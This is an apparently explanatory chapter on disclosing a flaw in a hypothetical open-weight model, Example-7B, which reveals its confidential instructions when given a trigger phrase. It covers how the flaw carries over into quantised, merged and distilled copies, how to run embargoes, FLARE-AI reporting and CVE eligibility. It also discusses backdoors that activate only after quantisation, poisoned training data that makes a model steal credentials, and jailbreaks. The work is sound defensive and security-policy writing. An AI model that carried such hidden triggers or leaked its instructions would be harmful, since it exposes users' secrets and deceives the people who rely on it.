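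The two studies seem to disagree about Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's copies in GPTQ and AWQ, another 4-bit format, refused harmful requests 21 and 23 points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant change, and Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with fewer jailbreaks. Different prompts may explain some of this, but the copies were different too. Two people who quantise the same model to the same format can get different weights if they use different software, settings or calibration text (sample text that some methods use to decide how to round). A result for one copy may therefore not hold for another with the same label.

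The studies agree more closely on Q4_K_M, a popular format for home computers. Kaya found no significant effect on either model tested with it. In Kadadekar's six models, it never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points on the main judge's labels, but one of the six still failed Kadadekar's overall safety check. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds no consistent effect from quantising a finished model, but reports that methods that train a model while quantising it tend to weaken its safeguards.

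Someone can also exploit the rounding. Kaya and Kadadekar both cite experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a model behaved well at full precision and badly once quantised. A clean result for Example-7B would not rule out a flaw like this in its 4-bit copies, so the tester has to run the copies themselves.

### Merged and distilled models

A merge can inherit a flaw from any of its parents, so the finder should run the test package on each parent as well as on the merge. If someone averages the weights of Example-7B with those of a fine-tune that no longer leaks, the merge's failure rate need not be halfway between theirs. A language model is not a linear function of its weights, so half of a harmful change may have almost all of the effect or almost none.

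One of Kaya's altered models is equivalent to a merge, and offers limited evidence of what merging can do. If W is the original weights and E the rounding error, the half-error version has weights W + ½E = ½W + ½(W + E), an equal merge of the original and its 4-bit copy. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 4-bit copy complied with jailbreaks 10.3 points less often than the original, and the half-error version 5.8 points less often. The merge showed roughly half the drop, but its two parents were almost identical. Most merges combine models that differ far more, so the finder can't assume the effect will halve in them too.

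What a distilled student learns from its teacher depends partly on the prompts its maker used. If Example-7B often gives a certain kind of bad answer to ordinary questions, the student's training data will include those answers and the student will probably learn to imitate them. A leak that needs a rare trigger phrase is less likely to be passed on this way, since the phrase may never appear in the prompts. But it could appear if the maker used prompts collected from real users, some of whom typed it. The student may also have inherited the flaw directly, if its maker started from a copy of Example-7B's weights. The finder should test a distilled student with the same package, and record what its maker discloses about the prompts and the starting weights.

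### Estimating how many descendants have the flaw

Testing all 430 descendants would mean downloading up to six terabytes of weights. The finder can instead have a program pick 60 of them at random and test those. Suppose 42 of the 60 leak. The Wilson interval for 42 in 60 is about 57% to 80%, so roughly 250 to 340 of the 430 descendants probably have the flaw. (The true interval is slightly narrower, because 60 is a large share of 430.)

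The sample has to be random for this to work. The 60 most popular descendants might be mostly quantised copies from a few accounts, and such copies could leak more or less often than the rest. The estimate also applies only to the 430 models on her list. Descendants her search missed may have changed more than those it found, and could well have a lower rate.

She has to decide in advance what counts as having the flaw. She could require that the interval for the leak rate with the trigger phrase lie entirely above the interval without it. If she sends 200 messages of each kind, a model that leaks on 40 with the phrase and none without it clearly qualifies. If it leaks on only 3 with the phrase and none without it, the intervals overlap, so she should list the model as uncertain and test it further. If weak leaks are common, the count of 42 is probably too low.

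A single random sample may also contain too few models of one kind. Suppose 50 of the 430 are adapters. A sample of 60 would include about seven, and if five of them leaked, the interval for adapters would run from 36% to 92%. Since the way a model was derived can make such a difference, she might sample each kind separately and then weight the results by the number of models of that kind.

The share of affected models is also a poor guide to the number of affected users, because one quantised copy may have more downloads than all the other descendants together. She should test that copy even if it isn't in the random sample, but in that case she should leave its result out of the estimate.

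## Reporting a flaw when nobody owns every copy

The finder knows which of ExampleLab's files leak their instructions, and she estimates that 250 to 340 of the 430 known descendants do too. Writing to one supplier, as she would for ordinary software, would not be enough, because the developer, several hundred other publishers, a hub and an unknown number of companies with private copies can each repair only their own part.

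The CERT Coordination Center's *CVD in a Nutshell* describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a process in which people keep asking what they should do with what they know, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". With open weights, somebody else nearly always needs to know, so the finder has to decide whom to tell first and when to stop telling people privately.

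### Who can act on what

ExampleLab can publish corrected weights and put a notice on its own page. It can also check its training data for the cause of the leak, which outsiders usually can't do. But it doesn't control anyone else's repository.

The publisher of a derived model can replace it, withdraw it or add a warning. Publishers with many users matter most, and an account that quantises popular models may have more users than the original developer. For example, one copy of DeepSeek's model had more than ten times as many downloads as DeepSeek's own upload.

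A hub can remove a repository or stop downloads without waiting for the owner to reply, and it can do this for hundreds of accounts in a day. However, it can't repair the models or reach copies people have already saved.

The maintainers of loading software can fix a flaw in the loader for every model at once. They can also make some dangerous files harmless, for example by preventing the loader from running pickle instructions. But they can do almost nothing about a leak that comes from the weights.

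Hosting services, which run models on their own machines for customers, come closest to being able to issue a software update. A service that runs Example-7B could filter out the trigger phrase right away and change the weights later, without its customers having to do anything.

Coordinators know whom to contact about a flaw, although they have no copies to repair themselves. When a flaw affects several suppliers' products, CERT/CC helps to ensure that all of them are told, and publishes a notice after 45 days or another agreed period. A coordinator can also stand in for a security team when a small developer doesn't have one. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) summarises official advice that suppliers can use an outside coordinator instead of, or alongside, their own disclosure programme.

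A CNA of last resort can issue a CVE identifier when no other numbering authority covers the product, but issuing one doesn't oblige anyone to fix the flaw.

### Whom to contact first

The best order for notifying people depends on which part of the model has the flaw. The finder should start with whoever can protect the most people, unless that person may have planted the flaw.

| Where the flaw is | Contact first | Contact next | Then |
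|---|---|---|---|
| Loading software | The software's maintainers | A coordinator, if several programs share the flaw or nobody replies | Hubs and hosting services, which need to update |
| Model file, apparently by accident | The file's publisher | The hub | Publishers who copied the file |
| Model file or weights, apparently on purpose | The hub | Hosting services that offer the model | Publishers who built on it, and the developer whose name it uses |
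| Weights of the original release | The original developer | A coordinator, the hub and large hosting services | Publishers of derived models, most used first |
| Weights of one derived model | That model's publisher | The hub | Publishers of models made from it |
| Application | The application's developer | The model's developer, if the model contributes | A coordinator, if other applications have the flaw |

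If someone seems to have planted the flaw, the finder should save the files and their digests before contacting anyone. Warning the culprit would give him time to replace the files or delete the account.

For Example-7B, whose flaw is in the original weights, she should write to ExampleLab. If her control tests had shown that Old-7B leaks just as often, she would have needed to start with Old-7B's developer and treat ExampleLab as a downstream publisher. Contacting the wrong developer first wastes time, because ExampleLab might retrain its model from a base that still has the flaw.

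She also needs to check that her messages are private. Anyone can start a discussion on a model's Hugging Face page, but everyone else can read it. This may be the only way to reach the many hobbyists who list no email address, so she should use it only to ask for a private contact.

### One report for many recipients

Writing separately to all these people takes time, and each may want different information. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for distributing reports. Its 34 authors include people from law, software security and machine learning.

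In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel say the standard report would identify the system, give the times involved, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, list the policies it violates, and include tags to help recipients decide what is urgent. For a flaw in a model's outputs, they recommend adding statistics on how often the bad output appears. The finder already has these, since her test package gives a failure rate with an interval.

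They also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected, including model hubs and application developers, and later to the public. They argue that this is needed because flaws often transfer, so a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. The need is even greater when models inherit flaws from a shared base model.

In 2026 some of the same people released FLARE-AI, a working version of the shared route. They first compared twelve existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026). The table compares six of them with FLARE-AI.

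| Reporting system | Accepts reports about | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 |
| AVID | Any system | 6 | 13–19 |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 15 | 53 |
| CISA | Any system | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | 6 | 17–30 |

The survey identified five problems:

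1. Researchers often don't know that a reporting route exists, or what will happen to their report.
2. It is unclear which flaws each system accepts, and the systems classify them in incompatible ways.
3. Forms leave out details that recipients need. Most ask for a model's name but have no standard field for its version or how the reporter reached it.
4. Recipients rarely pass reports on to others who are affected.
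5. Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children.

Only three of the twelve systems allow anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients told the researchers that this affects how urgently they must act.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about their design. The largest groups were academic researchers (14) and people from AI developers (nine). Others came from incident databases, bug bounty platforms and coordinators. Some security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. The published list of participants has no category for people who make fine-tunes or quantised copies, who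 might have raised different problems.

FLARE-AI deals with the disagreement by asking follow-up questions only when they apply. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report. For Example-7B, the finder would answer no, yes and no, and then get the questions for a vulnerability.

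The six required fields are a reporter identifier, the system, the kind of flaw, a description, its impact and a timestamp. Contact details are optional. The finder can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the leak, statistics, evidence files and her plans for publication.

FLARE-AI produces the report as JSON or JSON-LD, formats that other programs can read. JSON-LD labels each item with a shared vocabulary, so a program at CERT/CC can identify "Example-7B" as the affected system rather than the name of the person reporting it. The finder can download the report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, or choose recipients and have FLARE-AI send it to them.

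The system is less well suited to a flaw inherited by 430 descendants. When a report names a model, the system adds the relevant developer, which would help her reach ExampleLab but not a hobbyist who merged Example-7B with another model last year. The survey's list of details that a form might collect doesn't include file digests or a parent model, so she should put the purl and digests in the description and attach her list of descendants as evidence. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work, as well as whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

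Routing was also incomplete when the system came out. The launch post of 1 July, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), called it a demo that delivered reports only to "a few organizations". A reporter could select many more, but the demo only added most of their names to a list of intended recipients.

One working route for reports led to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connected to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC used to manage cases. CERT/CC experts would review a report and contact affected suppliers if that seemed justified, and they could issue a CVE identifier. On 17 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched its own replacement, VINCE-NT. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*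 (2026) reports that CISA planned to move active cases across within weeks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026), reports to the agency should now go through the new system. It is unclear whether FLARE-AI delivers reports to VINCE-NT.

For now, the finder can use FLARE-AI to write the report, but she should send it to the most important recipients herself and ask each to confirm receipt. The US government has also announced an AI vulnerability clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, quotes experts who consider the government's promises overblown but think the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to fix first.

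### When nobody answers

Some publishers will have abandoned their models, and others will ignore the report. Even large companies may not reply. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe how Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. His report included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automatic response.

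The CVE programme has a similar problem with abandoned software. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) on 30 July, Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools are finding flaws in old projects where it is unclear who should assign an identifier. These cases often go to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) of last resort, which may have to decide with incomplete technical information. If the responsible owner turns up later, the authorities involved may need to transfer the record.

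The forum discussed flaws that AI finds in software, not flaws in models, but the practice of making a provisional record and handing it over later would suit derived models too. If the publisher of a leaking fine-tune doesn't answer, a coordinator could record the flaw anyway and let the publisher correct the entry if they return. Waiting for every owner would let the least active publisher block the warning.

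Participants also described a sharp rise in reports, with some receiving ten times as many as before. Many were duplicates or wrong, and the wrong ones increasingly looked professional. Stig Palmquist of the Comprehensive Perl Archive Network, which distributes Perl software, argued that a report should contain only what a maintainer needs to understand and reproduce the flaw. Others wanted reports to include tests and proposed fixes.

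A hobbyist who gets a 40-page report on Example-7B may well assume it is like others he has received. The finder would do better to send him half a page with the name of his model and the exact commit, the result ("leaked in 41 of 200 trials with the phrase and none of 200 without it"), instructions for running the test, and what he can do about the flaw, such as rebuilding from ExampleLab's new weights once they exist. If she hasn't tested his model, she should tell him so, because perhaps a quarter of the descendants don't have the flaw.

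### Keeping a secret among 430 publishers

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date, usually so that someone can prepare a fix. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes guidance on embargoes that involve many parties. Its earlier guidance mostly assumed one finder and one supplier, according to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*. The newer version, FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), is for flaws that spread through supply chains. HackerOne's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* summarises it as six principles, including building trust, minimising exposure, responding quickly to early disclosure and using coordinators when appropriate.

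With 430 models, it is hard to both build trust and minimise exposure. Suppose each model has a different publisher, and each publisher independently leaks the secret with probability q. The chance that at least one of n publishers leaks it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Publishers told | Chance of a leak if q = 1% | Chance of a leak if q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 430 | 99% | 35% |

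The real value of q is unknown, but 1% seems optimistic for strangers who have signed nothing. Some of them might also want to exploit the flaw. Telling all 430 in confidence is therefore close to publishing it, except that attackers may learn of it before ordinary users do.

An embargo that lasts until everyone has a fix would also probably never end. ExampleLab might take months to retrain the model, or decide not to. Even if it releases new weights, everyone who fine-tuned the old ones would have to repeat that work.

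A short embargo among a few organisations still makes sense. ExampleLab can confirm the flaw, hosting services can filter the phrase, the hub can prepare a notice, and the accounts behind the most popular copies can get ready to replace them. If ten recipients account for most downloads, the finder can get much of the benefit of telling everyone with far less risk. Her list of descendants and the hub's download counts would help her choose the ten, though the counts only roughly indicate how many users each copy has.

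She should set the publication date at the start, and it shouldn't depend on a fix. CERT/CC's usual 45 days seems a reasonable limit, and two weeks may be enough if the recipients only need to add filters. If the flaw leaks early, she should publish at once. In Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami* (2026), FIRST's chief executive, Chris Gibson, says the average time before attackers exploit a software flaw has fallen to hours. He was citing a tracking website, and the figure may not apply to models, but a trigger phrase takes less skill to use than most software exploits.

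### Publishing early, or holding back the trigger

The case for publishing early is unusually strong for open weights, because a public notice may be the only way to reach most of the people affected. Someone who finds a flaw can't write to a company whose private fine-tune she has never heard of. Users can also protect themselves without a patch. For example, anyone who learns that Example-7B leaks its instructions can remove passwords from those instructions right away.

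Affected copies of a model may stay in use for years. A published software exploit gradually becomes less useful after the supplier releases a fix, but a published trigger for Example-7B will work on every unrepaired copy for as long as anyone runs it, including copies whose owners never see the notice.

The finder can avoid some of this conflict by publishing the warning without the phrase. FIRST's 2016 draft *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination* already includes a case in which limited information becomes public before a fix. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Her notice could name the affected files, describe the leak and give the failure rates, which is enough for most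 users to decide what to do.

Publishers need more than that, since they have to find out whether their own models leak. Giving each of them the test package would reveal the trigger, so she could instead ask a coordinator or university to run the test. A publisher would submit a model's address and get back a result such as "41 of 200". The tester would have to run the model on its own machines, because a publisher who hosted it could read the incoming prompts. Owners of private models might refuse to hand over their weights, and someone would have to pay for the service.

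Another idea is to publish a digest of the phrase, so that applications can compare it with digests of the phrases in incoming messages and block a match. This works badly for short triggers. A vocabulary of 20,000 words gives about 8 trillion three-word phrases, and a graphics card that tries 10 billion a second would get through them in under 15 minutes. Six random words would take too long to guess, but a natural sentence is much easier. A user could also avoid the filter with a small change of wording that still triggers the leak.

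Holding back the phrase won't keep it secret forever. Once people know that Example-7B has a trigger, they can search the weights for it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues have shown that models can leak the examples used to train a backdoor into them. But the search takes some skill, so withholding the phrase for a few months gives publishers time to test and hosting services time to add filters. After that, she could give the full package to anyone with a good reason to ask, and publish it once she judges that doing so would help defenders more than attackers.

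Jailbreaks are different because the user of the model is also the attacker, and he won't install a fix that makes his own copy refuse. He also doesn't need a secret prompt, since people can cheaply remove an open model's refusals and others have already posted versions without them. Keeping a jailbreak for Example-7B confidential therefore does little to protect the public from misuse of that model. The better reason to keep it confidential is that the same prompt may work on closed models, whose developers can usually fix the problem for all their users. Whoever finds the jailbreak should test this where they have permission and tell those developers before publishing.

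### Legal protection for the finder

Researchers who test closed models worry that the company will close their account or sue them. Longpre and Appel note that terms of service often prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which good testing may require. They ask companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's published rules.

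The finder can test open weights on her own computer without an account, so ExampleLab can't cut off her access. She still has to follow the model's licence, and she needs permission to test a copy that someone else hosts. A safe harbour from ExampleLab would not bind the hosting service, the hub or the publishers of derived models. She may therefore need several safe harbours for a single flaw, and most hobbyists who publish derived models have probably never considered offering one.

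Confidentiality agreements are a greater danger to her plan. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons require participants to sign one. Anthropic's forbids them to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without consent. If the finder accepted a reward from ExampleLab on such terms, she might lose the right to warn the other 430 publishers. Before signing, she should ask for written permission to contact the publishers, coordinators and governments. Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks is a better example. It requires no confidentiality agreement, allows researchers to publish once they have agreed on the timing, and leaves them free to tell other affected companies.

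### Who has a legal duty to act

The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document how it was made, among other duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies such a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × weights × tokens. If ExampleLab trained its seven billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. A hobbyist who fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, or one part in 150,000. He would need some 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. If he can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 800 billion tokens for a model of this size. Almost none of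 the 430 publishers will become providers this way. (Quantising a model takes very little computing power, although it can change the model's behaviour a great deal.)

ExampleLab itself is probably a provider. But the Act requires providers to report serious incidents with general-purpose models only when a model poses "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Example-7B took about a sixteenth of that, so ExampleLab would normally have no duty under this rule to report the leak.

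The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to ordinary vulnerability reporting. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and send more detail within 72 hours. A company that sells an application with Example-7B inside it would have to report the leak if attackers were using it against its customers. The finder's own test results wouldn't trigger the duty, because they don't show that attackers are exploiting the leak.

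It is less clear whether the Act covers model weights published without any code. The Act defines software as computer code, and lawyers could argue either way about whether a file of learned numbers qualifies. The Act also applies only to products supplied as part of a commercial activity, which leaves out most hobbyists, and hosting a product doesn't by itself make a hub its supplier.

The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A foundation that looks after a popular model loader could well be one. Stewards must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they are involved in developing the software, so the foundation could be legally required to report such a flaw in the loader, which it could also fix for everyone. It would have little to report or repair if the flaw were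 in a model's weights.

Neither law requires an independent finder to report anything, or ExampleLab to track down models that other people made from its weights. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will have to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. A company that discovers the leak in its own product would then have to tell ExampleLab, but not the other publishers who built on Example-7B.

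## Getting an identifier: CVE and the other catalogues

The finder, ExampleLab and the publishers she has reached may each describe the leak differently. A CVE identifier would give them one name for it, and most companies' scanning software looks for CVE identifiers. She can get one only if a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) agrees that the leak is a vulnerability in a product. The CVE programme wrote its rules with software and hardware in mind, and people disagree about whether a model's weights can qualify.

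### What the CVE rules count as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A model that reveals confidential instructions could fit this second part, even though nobody can identify a faulty line of code.

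Several rules help the finder. A CNA must not refuse an identifier solely because the product is AI. It should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, so a flaw can get one even if ExampleLab can't repair every copy. If a CNA can't decide whether to assign an identifier after a good-faith effort, it should lean towards assigning one, so that people can at least discuss the problem under a shared name.

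Under other CVE rules, behaviour should not count as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. Getting past a detector should not count either, unless the product fails to detect a specific pattern it is claimed to detect. CNAs should not assign CVE IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available, which excludes a company's private fine-tune. They also must not assign them to flaws that someone built in for teaching or research, which seems to exclude demonstrations such as BadEngram.

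The rules on malicious products make a distinction that is hard to apply to models. A CNA must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, but it may treat a product as one if someone has modified it to become malicious. A precedent in ordinary software is CVE-2024-3094, which Red Hat assigned in March 2024 to a backdoor that an attacker had hidden in two versions of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. If an intruder altered ExampleLab's own release, the case would be much the same. A pickle file that a criminal wrote from scratch to steal passwords is malware. A doctored copy of Example-7B under a stranger's account falls between the two, and the CNA can decide whether to treat it as a vulnerability.

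The CNA whose scope fits best, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the case goes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. The Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, get another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. These deadlines don't apply while a flaw is secret. If ExampleLab were a CNA and refused during the embargo, the finder would have to use the programme's dispute process or wait until she published.

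Some model developers are already CNAs. OpenAI, for example, assigns identifiers for flaws that outsiders report in its products and services (OpenAI, 2025). Its policy covers technical security vulnerabilities that could compromise its systems, its data or the software it distributes. This description fits a bug in a coding tool better than a jailbreak of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model.

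### What the programme has published about AI

The CVE programme's AI working group dates from August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran. Minutes from the CVE Program (2025) show that in January 2025 the group was running a survey on CVE assignment and trying to agree on terms and limits. The CVE Board wanted a blog post to set out the group's findings and collect reactions, so that later formal guidance would not surprise people.

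The post, "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities", appeared on 18 February 2025. The group then sought comments from CNAs and other AI groups, according to minutes from the following day (CVE Program, 2025). A post like this can't change the rules without the CVE Board's approval.

By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, focused on prompt injection and on bugs in how programs load models. CVE Board minutes record the group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. Board members asked for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The playbook's two main topics both concern the software around a model, so it may not help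 much with a leak that comes from the weights.

In 2026 the programme turned its attention to AI that finds flaws in ordinary software. CISA wants AI companies to play a bigger role in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Under CVE Program guidance, AI developers that act as CNAs should not assign an identifier when an attacker could reach the flaw only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. The CVE Program forum in July supported more work on data standards but reached no clear consensus on wider changes. Someone who finds a flaw in a model's weights therefore still depends on the general rules and the judgement of the CNA they approach.

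### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most proposed CVE identifiers for models describe bugs in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or statistical properties that many models share, such as memorising data. NVIDIA thinks people should track supply-chain tampering by other means.

NVIDIA decides whether a model should get an identifier by asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and remedy it. NVIDIA believes the answer to both questions is nearly always no.

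NVIDIA compares the situation to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data from a database one bit at a time through carefully written queries. The database works as designed. The fault is in the application that passed on the attacker's queries, and the application's developer can fix it. NVIDIA then applies the same reasoning to each class of attack.

| Attack | Cause, according to NVIDIA | Where an identifier would belong |
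|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights or copying a model's behaviour | Unlimited queries or overly detailed outputs | The application or service |
| Recovering training data | Normal inference, without enough protection around it | The application |
| Jailbreaks and other adversarial inputs | The application doesn't detect or limit hostile queries | The application |
| Code that runs when someone loads a model | An unsafe file format or a flaw in the framework | The framework |
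| Poisoned training data that plants a backdoor | The weights themselves | Possibly the model |

A record for GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, shows how well this can work. The record, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private discussion. It gives a severity of 6.4 out of 10 and lists three ranges of affected versions, such as those from 17.8 up to but not including 17.8.2, so an administrator can tell which version to install. An identifier for the language model inside GitLab would be much less useful, because the same model might be harmless in a product with no access to private discussions.

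The argument is weaker for open weights in two rows of the table. One is theft of the weights, which is unnecessary when anyone can download them. The other is a model revealing its training data. To prevent this, NVIDIA recommends monitoring queries or using differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single record can affect the result. An application can monitor its own users, but not someone who has downloaded the model to extract patients' letters from it. Differential privacy could help in that case, but language model developers normally have to apply it during training, so it is their responsibility.

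NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome. It publishes the Nemotron models, which would benefit from a rule against assigning identifiers to weights. But it also publishes frameworks for running models, and these would receive the identifiers instead, so its position isn't purely self-serving. NVIDIA is also a CNA for its own products, so it would normally make the first decision on any flaw reported in Nemotron.

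### Replies to NVIDIA

Users can benefit from a name even when there is no patch. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security described CVE as a naming system at the July forum, according to CVE Program notes. He was talking about the rising number of software flaws, but the point applies to models too. Once Example-7B's leak has an identifier, a company can use it to search its products and ask its suppliers whether they are affected. Zafran, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, says defenders find it harder to write detection rules or set response deadlines for a data-poisoning attack that has no shared name.

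A flaw can also be specific to one set of weights. All language models may be open to some kind of jailbreak, but only Example-7B and some of its descendants reveal their instructions when given this particular phrase. The finder's control tests on Old-7B and unrelated models are direct evidence of this, so the answer to NVIDIA's second question is yes.

The comparison with SQL injection fails here. A database's manual describes what each query does, so an application's developer can learn which inputs are dangerous, but Example-7B's documentation doesn't mention the trigger phrase. An application's owner can't filter a phrase she has never heard of, and if hundreds of applications use the model, most of their owners won't learn about the leak unless the model has an entry.

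NVIDIA's repeated claim that the model is working as designed can also mean two things. If it means that the program multiplies the numbers correctly, it is true of a backdoored model too, and NVIDIA's exception for backdoors makes no sense. If it means that the model does what its developer intended, then a model that reveals instructions it was supposed to keep confidential has failed. MITRE takes a broader view in its notes on AI weaknesses, explaining that CWE mostly describes weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code, configuration or data.

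*Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between vulnerability disclosure and AI security, partly agrees with NVIDIA. It argues that ordinary cybersecurity reporting falls short for attacks on AI, but also finds general AI reporting inadequate for security. It proposes a way to combine the two and discusses what kind of body could run the combined system.

The CVE rules contain a more useful test than asking whether models are software. When a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functions, the CNA must determine whether there was a secure way to use them. If there was, each vulnerable application gets its own identifier; otherwise, one identifier covers the underlying problem. GitLab could have used a language model securely, for example by limiting what the model could read. It is harder to see how anyone could securely use a model with an unknown trigger that makes it steal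 credentials, except by denying it all access to credentials.

### A backdoor, a leak and a jailbreak

Suppose an outsider poisons ExampleLab's training data, and the finished model steals project credentials whenever a message contains a certain phrase. The answer to both of NVIDIA's questions is yes, and the CVE rules allow an identifier. NVIDIA still thinks supply-chain checks are often a better response than an identifier. But ExampleLab would have signed the poisoned weights itself, so they would pass those checks.

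If a stranger posts a doctored copy instead, NVIDIA's preference makes more sense. Anyone who compares the copy with ExampleLab's signed release can see that the weights differ, and the hub can delete the copy. An identifier would still help people who had already downloaded it. It makes no sense to give a criminal supplier the first chance to assign one, but a security company that is a CNA, such as HiddenLayer, might do it.

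The leak the finder actually found is harder to classify, because she doesn't know whether anyone planted it. NVIDIA limits its exception to deliberate poisoning, but neither of the two questions in its test involves intent. An accidental leak that appears only in these weights exposes users just as much as a deliberate one, and they need the same information to protect themselves. The exception should therefore cover both under NVIDIA's own test.

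A CNA might still refuse, arguing that application developers shouldn't rely on a model to keep its instructions secret, so the leak violates no security policy. She would have a better chance if ExampleLab's page claims that the model protects its instructions, or if she can show an application where the leak gives an attacker access to something. If the CNA remains undecided, the rule about doubtful cases favours assigning an identifier.

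A jailbreak of Example-7B would usually fail both NVIDIA's test and the CVE programme's, because a user who jailbreaks her own copy gains no access to anyone else's data. The same prompt may also work on unrelated models, so an identifier would not identify a single flaw that anybody could fix. NVIDIA is right about most such cases.

An application can get an identifier, however, if a jailbreak lets a stranger read its private data, as happened with GitLab's product. A guard model, which screens messages for other models, might also qualify. If its publisher explicitly claims that it detects a specific attack pattern and it doesn't, the CNA may treat the failure as a vulnerability under the rule on getting past detectors.

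### How many CVE records concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) analysed about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Maugeri used some AI agents to classify the records and others to criticise the results. The system labelled about 1.57% of the records (roughly 2,000) as relevant to AI. About two thirds of these were traditional flaws in software used to build or run AI. The rest, about 0.52% of all the records (some 670), involved attacks on AI itself, such as adversarial inputs. Maugeri found more records of this kind from 2024 onwards, but several types of attack were still rare.

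These percentages are so small that classification errors could change them substantially. If the system wrongly labelled 0.5% of the unrelated records as AI, that would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole group of attacks on AI. Maugeri recommends more detailed records and using sources beyond the CVE list, such as the full text of suppliers' advisories.

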